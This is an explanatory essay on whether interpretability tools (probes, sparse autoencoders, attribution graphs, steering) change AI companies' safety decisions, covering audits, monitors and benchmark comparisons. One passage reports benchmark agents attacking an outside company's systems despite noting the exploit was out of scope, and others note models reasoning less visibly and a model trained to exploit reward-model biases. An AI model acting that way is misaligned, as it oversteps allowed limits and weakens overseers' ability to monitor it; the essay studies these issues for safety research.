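# The gap between interpretability research and its use in industry AI safety work

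## What it takes for an interpretability finding to change a decision

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. The field exists because companies train language models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Engineers run huge amounts of text through a network, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until its predictions are good. The engineers can inspect every number in the finished model and still can't say why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct a program's logic from its compiled form.

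VandeHei and Allen (2026), in their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, report that every frontier lab now has a team trying to figure out what its own AI is doing. It is much less clear how often these teams' findings change what the companies do. Orgad et al. (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability*, count hundreds of interpretability papers a year and complain that the insights rarely inform changes to models, training, deployment or policy.

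### The basic tools

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are the model's activations, and all the tools below work on them.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains it with an imaginary model of three neurons. Researchers give the model many texts about cats and average the activations to get a "cat direction", say [0.8, 0, 0.35]. To probe a new text, they multiply its activations by the cat direction entry by entry and add up the results. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] score 0.665 and activations of [0.1, 0.9, 0] score 0.08, so a cut-off between the two can separate texts about cats from other texts. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and researchers are more likely to look for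 harmful requests than for cats, but a linear probe does the same arithmetic. Its results also depend heavily on the texts used to train it. If they were all about pets, the probe may miss a passage on feline anatomy.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require someone to name the concept beforehand. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and the items are themselves learned in training. Researchers developed the method because single neurons seldom stand for single concepts. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread, so no neuron means anything by itself. A good dictionary would have one item for each pair. Researchers call the items features and usually label each with the concept it seems to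 track. Anthropic's interpretability team extracted a large number of such features from a one-layer model in October 2023, according to the team's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that seemed to represent God, in a model of only 512 neurons.

Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs. In steering, they add a direction to strengthen a behaviour or subtract one to weaken it. Subtracting the cat direction, for example, should make the model talk less about cats. Anthropic did something similar when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company built a probe for the model's recognition that someone was testing it, then suppressed that concept to see what would happen.

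An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others while a model answered one prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced that answer from Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step that represented Texas. They could also manipulate that step, which is better evidence than the graph alone.

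All of these are white-box methods, meaning that they read or change a model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. An auditor who tests a model only by asking it questions is using a black-box method, and so is a monitor that reads the chain of thought. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses finer categories. It defines white-box access as full access, including the weights and permission to fine-tune the model, and counts seeing only some activations as a form of grey-box access. This distinction matters for outside auditors because a company can give them access to some of a model's internals without giving them full access.

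### When a finding is actionable

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls interpretability research actionable if its insights about a model "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". The paper defines an action as a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise.

The hardest condition to meet is that the decision would have been different without the finding. Suppose a probe reveals that a model flatters its users, and the developer retrains it. If user complaints would have led to the same retraining in the same week, the finding was correct but not actionable.

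Orgad and colleagues treat actionability as a matter of degree along two dimensions: concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely someone has specified the action. It ranges from a remark that the work "could inform safety research" to an exact specification with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps outside interpretability. It is lowest when the action is an untested hypothesis.

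Orgad and colleagues' example of work low on both dimensions is a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which proposed that certain layers of a language model behave like a memory of keys and values. Roughly, one set of weights recognises a pattern in the text and another supplies the content that goes with it. The paper recommended no specific action. A year later, Meng and colleagues built on that view to edit facts in a model by changing its weights directly, without full retraining, and measured the results. Orgad and colleagues rate that work high on both dimensions. The pair is a good reason not to dismiss work that is low on both, and Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative for the field. They also say, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, that most existing work is low on both.

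A finding that scores high on both dimensions is still some way from use. In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to carry out the proposed action themselves and demonstrate its effects. A model-editing method can pass that test even if no AI company ever uses it to edit a product. Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they also rate high on both dimensions, is closer to industry practice. Researchers disagree about how much of the field should aim at this sort of use. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced its own turn towards it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

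### Five decisions

Inside an AI company, a finding about a model's internals can bear on at least five decisions.

1. What an audit concludes. Before a release, a team searches the model for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that this was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, for instance interpretability-based ones, as VandeHei and Allen report.
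2. What a monitor flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, recounts how probes began as a diagnostic technique and became active safety monitors. They are cheap because they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway, where the alternative is a second language model that reads all the text.
3. How engineers correct a model. They can retrain it, change its training data, edit its weights or steer it. Orgad and colleagues hope for "surgical" fixes that leave everything else intact, and concede that these are not yet fully practical.
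4. What investigators blame an incident on. A model that plants a security hole in a program may have been confused or may have been working against its developer, and the two call for very different responses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's team that such investigations often hinge on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.
5. Whether the company releases the model. The audit feeds into this decision, but so do commercial pressures, and the people who make it are usually not the people who read activations.

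### What a test is worth

Decision theory has a measure for how much a piece of information matters to a choice, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply it to explanations of AI models. The value of information is the best result that a decision-maker can expect with the information, minus the best that the same person can expect without it:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

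Here $s$ is the unknown state of the world, $a$ the action, $u$ the payoff and $v$ the signal, such as a test result. In the left-hand term, the decision-maker sees the signal before picking the best action. If the same action is best whatever the signal, the two terms are equal and the information has no value, however accurate it is.

In an invented example, a developer must decide whether to release a model, and 3% of models are bad. Releasing a bad model causes a loss of 100. Delaying any model causes a loss of 5 but gives the developer enough time to repair a bad one. Without a test, the developer should release, because the expected loss is 3 from releasing and 5 from delaying. Delay becomes the better choice only when the chance that the model is bad exceeds 5%.

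The developer could now add a white-box test that catches 80% of bad models and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Among 1,000 models, 30 of them bad, the test would flag 24 bad models and 97 good ones. A flagged model would then have a 19.8% chance of being bad, so the developer should delay it. Delaying all 121 flagged models would produce a loss of 605, and releasing the six bad models the test misses would produce a loss of 600. The total loss would be 1,205, or about 1.2 per model, which is about 1.8 per model less than without the test.

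If the share of good models wrongly flagged rises to 50%, the saving disappears. The test still flags 24 bad models, but it also flags 485 good ones, so only 4.7% of the flagged models are bad. Delaying all 509 would cost 2,545, while releasing them would cost 2,400, so the developer releases every model, flagged or not.

| | No test | 10% false flags | 50% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad models caught | none | 80% | 80% |
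| Share of flagged models that are bad | – | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Best response to a flag | – | delay | release anyway |
| Expected loss per model | 3 | about 1.2 | 3 |

The two tests have the same detection rate, so a paper that reported only that rate would make them look equally good. The break-even point is about 47% false flags.

Whether a finding changes a decision depends on the stakes as well as the test. If the cost of a delay rises from 5 to 20, perhaps because a competitor is about to launch, the better test becomes worthless too, even though the interpretability research hasn't changed. A model it flags is bad 19.8% of the time, and the developer would now need a probability above 20% to hold the model back.

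A white-box test adds nothing if the developer already runs a black-box test that flags exactly the same models. It adds little more if the two tests are equally good and make their mistakes independently. A black-box test that catches 80% of bad models and falsely flags 10% of good ones passes 879 of the 1,000 models, and only six of those are bad. A white-box test with the same rates, run on the 879, catches about five of the six but also flags 87 good models, so the extra saving is 0.02 per model. With a 1% false-flag rate, the saving would be about 0.4. The second test has to find rarer failures, so it needs to be considerably more precise than the first.

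### Four conditions

To change a decision, a finding must be true, add to what simpler methods show, arrive in time, and reach someone who can act on it.

The evidence needed to call a finding true depends on the decision. A monitor needs flags that are usually right, even if nobody knows why the internal signal behind them works. An explanation of an incident needs stronger evidence, because it claims that a particular internal step caused a particular act. Orgad and colleagues propose that researchers intervene on the components they have identified and check that the predicted change follows while unrelated behaviour stays the same. Current tools only partly meet this standard. When Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs, it described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took (Anthropic, 2025). In its account of the underlying research, Anthropic said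 that even on short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that some of the mechanisms it showed might be artefacts of the tools.

To show that a finding adds something, researchers have to compare it with a baseline, the simpler method a developer would otherwise use. Orgad and colleagues object that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with one another. For example, if researchers use SAE features to steer a model toward refusing harmful requests, they need to test whether this works better than a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning.

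Sometimes the baseline is very strong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent's written reasoning, which investigators read afterwards. The agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded that they should continue. A probe that agreed with the transcript would have added very little evidence about whether the agent had registered that the attack was out of bounds.

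The baseline can also get weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If that continues, a probe that was redundant last year could become useful without being improved.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Explanations help people because people are not ideal reasoners. The proof doesn't rule out useful findings in an audit, because it takes the model as fixed, while in an audit the model is the unknown. Two models can give the same answer to the same question and differ internally, in which case the activations hold information that the text lacks. The case for white-box auditing depends on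 such pairs being common enough to matter.

Interpretability tools differ greatly in speed, which limits the decisions they can inform. A monitor has to flag a request before the harm is done, and a probe can do so because it runs alongside the model. Attribution graphs are far too slow for this. Anthropic estimated that understanding one takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, whereas the reasoning of current models runs to thousands. An incident investigator may have weeks, which is enough time to do this for a few well-chosen prompts. A finding has to arrive before a release to change the release decision, and even a day later it can at best help with the repair.

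Whether a finding changes a decision also depends on who receives it. Orgad and colleagues point out that a developer can use an analysis of single training examples, while a policymaker or auditor needs a summary of the whole system. They also list other barriers, including academic incentives and closed weights. Some of the people who might act on a finding work outside the company. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers are to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

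Even a person with the right finding and the authority to act on it may gain little from it. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. They also ran a small mock audit with two models, one trained on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human auditor and had to judge from SAE features which kind of model it was examining. The three most important features held nearly all the information useful for the task, but seeing them made the judge only 2 percentage points more accurate, and seeing five made it 4 points more accurate. Because the judge was not a human, the exact figures should not be given much weight, but it missed most of the improvement that the features made possible.

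## Why explanations of a model's internals are hard to rely on

An explanation of a model's internals can fail in four ways. It can leave out part of the computation. A different explanation can fit the evidence equally well. Researchers can mislabel its parts. It can also describe something that is present in the activations but that the model never uses. Most of the evidence for these failures comes from people who build interpretability tools.

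### What an explanation leaves out

The training of a sparse autoencoder balances two aims. Call the model's activation $x$. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ of length 1 and a strength $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is inactive and positive otherwise. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i$$

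The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt copy $\hat{x}$. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature and so keeps the list short enough for a person to read.

The penalty guarantees some error. Suppose a concept has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and is present with strength $a$. If the autoencoder records it at strength $f$, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$. This is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at $f = 0$ if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, which leaves the concept out. With $\lambda = 1$, the autoencoder records a concept of strength 2 at 1.5 and omits a concept of strength 0.4.

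*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates some of the model's layers instead of copying a single activation. The sparsity penalty levels off for strong features, so it shrinks them less, but training can still reduce the penalty by dropping weak ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised error of 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy.

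The error is only an average distance between lists of numbers and doesn't measure how much the missing information matters, so that figure doesn't mean we understand 78% of the model. Suppose a concept makes up half of an activation's squared size whenever it appears, but appears on only one token in 100,000. Leaving it out of the dictionary would raise the average error by only 0.0005 percentage points, even if the concept were an intention to deceive the user. A large error could also consist of harmless details about punctuation.

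Researchers can also run the model on the rebuilt activations and measure how much worse it gets. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of this kind on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. That is a big loss, but the test doesn't show which abilities were lost. The paper also cites work showing that much of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the original activation, so the dictionaries may be systematically missing some kinds of structure.

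In an attribution graph, the missing part appears as "error nodes", which influence other steps but can't be interpreted. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, someone uses scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the transcoder on. The gap is a problem for safety work because attackers write unusual prompts on purpose.

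Some omissions come from the design of the tool. The transcoder does not replace the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, so a graph can show that information moved without showing why. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks B as correct, but omits how the model worked out that 1945 was right.

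The features an SAE finds also depend on the text it was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on chats had good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on general text did not.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

Matching a model's outputs perfectly would not establish how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of part of a model, could have zero error on its training text but still compute those outputs by different steps than the model does, and produce wrong outputs on unfamiliar text.

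Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on chance. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, differed. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. An algorithm matched the two sets of features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back.

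Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. So a team that trains one SAE and finds no feature for flattery has learned very little about whether the model represents flattery.

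The extent of the problem depends on the kind of SAE. Dictionaries trained with the simple penalty in the formula above overlapped more, and earlier studies found over 90% overlap between smaller dictionaries of this kind on GPT-2. Longer training also increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, so one of the main ways to reduce the reconstruction error makes this problem worse.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) studied the effect of SAE size by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improved the smaller SAE's performance, so its dictionary was incomplete. Others could replace features it already had. Leask also trained SAEs on the dictionaries themselves and found that features from a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a small one, so the large dictionary doesn't consist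 of basic units. The paper recommends looking for other ways to find such units or choosing a size that suits the task.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed that many features seemed to make the model say the same word, which suggested that each feature stood for something narrower than saying that word. To check, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

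In June 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues) reported a more reassuring result. It estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information useful for reconstructing activations and predicting text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, they covered the same low-dimensional regions of the activations from one run to the next, even though the individual features differed.

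A safety team could therefore train several dictionaries and give more weight to features that recur across them. Some risk would remain, because "most of the information" is an average over ordinary text, and the behaviour an auditor worries about may be rare.

Explanations of whole mechanisms can differ as well. One group of researchers has evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show something like a lookup table, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". In a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute the difference to the transcoder's training objective, which encourages the transcoder to preserve information but not the geometry of the model's representation. Ameisen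 and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and they may be right, but someone with only the graphs would not have guessed that the model represents numbers along a helix.

### Wrong labels

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Suppose that a label fits 95% of the strongest tenth of a feature's activations and 20% of the rest. Overall, it is right

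$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.275$$

or 27.5% of the time. A researcher who reads only the strongest examples would think the label almost perfect.

The same label could still be good enough for some uses. If a monitor flagged only the strongest tenth of activations, 95% of those it flagged would fit the label. It would also miss about two-thirds of the activations that fit the label, because only 9.5 of every 27.5 are in the strongest tenth. This calculation leaves out passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe how a specific feature can take over cases from a general one, so that a feature for US cities, for instance, does not activate on New York and Los Angeles.

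Arithmetic is a good place to check labels because researchers can test a feature on every sum in a range. Ameisen and colleagues tested features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For example, they had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be much worse for something like refusals, where a model may have dozens of features that differ only slightly.

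The label can also depend on the choice of example texts. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also cite evidence that arbitrarily chosen directions can have plausible explanations. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that the feature is a real unit of the model's computation.

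Researchers can score a feature's label by using it to predict which passages will activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose did this with 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Natural language autoencoders don't use fixed labels. One model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text, but the text can contain made-up content.

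### Present but unused

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses what the probe reads. To find out, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the behaviour changes. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the edited activation is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

An imaginary model has two numbers in its activation. The first is high when a request mentions a weapon, and the second is high when the request is harmful. The model refuses if the second number is above 0.5. A probe is trained to detect harmful requests, using data in which every harmful request mentions a weapon and no harmless one does. It can be 100% accurate on that data by reading only the first number, even though the model uses the second to decide whether to refuse.

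For a harmful request with activations [0.9, 0.8], removing the probe's direction leaves [0, 0.8], and the model still refuses. Removing the other direction leaves [0.9, 0], and the model complies. The probe was accurate because harmful requests in the data tended to mention weapons, so it would miss a harmful request that doesn't mention one.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a real example of why a feature's activity is not enough to show that it affects an answer. Anthropic researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training. These biases included a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem and a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers found a feature related to these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, so they could not tell from its activity alone which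 answers it affected.

Suppressing a group of such features lowered the probability that the model would start the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. For a question about the best ingredient to put in a soup, the attribution graph showed only a weak path from the same features to the answer "chocolate", and several stronger paths that bypassed them. Pushing the features below zero still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the weak path had some influence.

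Removal experiments can mislead too. Anthropic's researchers found parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied, so blocking one path may change little even if the model normally uses it. An edit can also produce activations unlike any seen in training, and the model may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the concept being removed. Removing a random direction of similar size helps check for this by showing how much damage any edit of that size would do.

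### How much attribution graphs explain

Anthropic's researchers reported in March 2025 that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so there is no reason to expect the same rate on the prompts an incident investigator would care about.

Experienced researchers could often spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though validation took longer. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each explained prompt takes four to eight hours of work before validation, including the failed attempts. Part of the work is making the graphs readable. Even after automatic pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand.

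Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit for steps whose inputs are mostly features. Ameisen and colleagues made one graph, which they present as representative, with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model. It scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to automate the grouping. The attempt scored 0.53 and 0.83 on two graphs about capital cities, which is a very small test on a well-studied question.

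*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) presents an efficient way to estimate which part of a given size best reproduces a model's full output. The researchers found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the model's most likely next tokens. This makes a compact explanation of the most likely answer look more feasible. It also makes matching that answer a weaker test of an explanation, because an explanation could pass while omitting most of the model.

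A mechanism that researchers already understand is a harder test. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Certain neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small and made an attribution graph for that prompt.

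Goodfire's researchers found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but their results were less clear. One of the most influential features promoted large years whatever the starting year was, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, although in ordinary text it was active in many other contexts. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which is no help in this task, and responded most strongly to phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire could not explain why a feature's effect often didn't match what activated it, but suggested that combining many prompts might give a clearer result. The researchers could compare the graph with a known answer, but someone investigating a new behaviour would not have one and would have trouble telling which features were part of the mechanism.

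### When a partial explanation is enough

People who use these tools reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Lindsey and colleagues treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses to confirm with other methods, and argue that existing tools, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions.

The Dallas example supports such explanations. Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Whatever the error nodes left unexplained, the model had an intermediate step that represented the state, and changing it changed the answer. The researchers had also chosen their labels and groupings before they measured the effects, so they couldn't have chosen them to fit the results.

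A second method adds more when it is independent of the first. If a wrong explanation passes any given check 20% of the time, it passes two independent checks 4% of the time. But if both checks rely on the same flawed dictionary, the second may add almost nothing. Anthropic's interventions have some of this weakness because they use the transcoder's own features. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. In addition, the design of the experiment guarantees some of the effects inside the model. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, which the Dallas experiment produced.

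Confirmation of this kind can show that a step exists, but it can't rule out other computation, which an auditor looking for deception would want to do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* says its method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so a search that found no problem should reduce suspicion of a model only very modestly.

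## Interpretability tools compared with simpler methods

An engineer can accept an incomplete explanation if it leads to a tool that works better than the alternatives, which usually take little work. To change a model's behaviour, an engineer can rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. To detect something, they can train a simple probe on the model's activations or have a second model read the output. A tool that performs worse than these baselines may still be good science, but product developers have little reason to switch to it.

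Comparing interpretability tools with each other doesn't show an engineer whether they work better than simpler methods. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation, so that people have far fewer features to look through. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred this SAE's features to an ordinary SAE's as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out the right turn from a set of ten (74% against 95%). These early results help someone who has already decided to use an SAE, but they don't show whether either SAE describes a conversation better than Sonnet 4.6 would if simply asked to read the text.

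### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretability tools with simple methods on the same tests. It used two layers from each of two small open Google models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features. The methods that learn from examples used 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

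In the detection test, a method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. To make this harder, some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction and also work the concept into its answer. A language model judged each answer and gave 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

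$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero anywhere scores 0. This is a sensible way to score steering, because strong steering can make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge and fail to answer the question. With every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as Wu and colleagues increased the strength. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to measure the score.

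| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, best variant (LoReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning, common low-cost variant (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Plain linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
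| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction for both tasks. It scored more than three times as high as the SAE, and would have looked very successful if they had compared it only with other ways of steering activations, but prompting scored much higher still. Prompting's score also rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE's score barely changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but companies train their newest models hard to follow instructions, so prompting is unlikely to be a weaker baseline on those models.

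The results were closer for detection. The best method, difference in means, is nearly the same as the "cat direction" from the first section. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAE features did badly at first, in large part because of their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training texts, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But an engineer who has collected those texts can use them to train a probe, which scored 0.940. Counting words, which doesn't use the model's internals, scored 0.914.

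Choosing features that were better for detection did not improve steering. The mismatch was more extreme for the plain probe, which was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A direction can therefore reveal a concept without changing what the model does.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas, so the SAEs' results partly reflect bad labelling. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested how much better SAEs do with good labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature in two layers of the larger Gemma model, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that this frequency predicted best. They then steered with the 50 features that best predicted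 their tags.

With the labels from several of the sites, the SAE features scored close to LoRA's AxBench result but still below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the original AxBench concepts and did not train it on the new ones. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also started from features that had a good label, whereas an engineer starts from a behaviour and needs a feature that matches it.

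Prompting still ranks first in the 2026 result, but the result suggests that the SAEs' worst AxBench scores were due more to poor labels than to poor dictionaries. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with features in products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research, as a way to confirm that a label is right.

### A prediction about unfamiliar attacks

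Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a more specific reason to expect SAEs to beat simpler methods at some task. A plain probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones like the mentions of weapons in the previous section's example, whereas a sparse probe can use only a few SAE features. If those features stand for real concepts such as danger or violence, the sparse probe should rely on fewer accidental patterns and work better on unfamiliar data. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) reports a test of this prediction.

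The probes were trained to recognise harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. The training set had about 4,000 examples, some wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The test on unfamiliar data used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. It also included requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

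The prediction that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar data was wrong. The plain probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on that data, which left almost no room for improvement. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

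A second experiment helps explain this. Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on the SAE's rebuilt copy of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered AUROC by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The information the SAE left out mattered mainly on unfamiliar data, so testing only on familiar data would not have revealed the problem.

Flaws in the SAE may not fully explain this result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would perform worse than a plain probe. The SAE also helped improve the plain probe. While inspecting the SAE's features, the team noticed that a question-mark feature separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned the data before the final comparison so that the plain probe could no longer learn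 this spurious difference.

### What happens when the baseline improves

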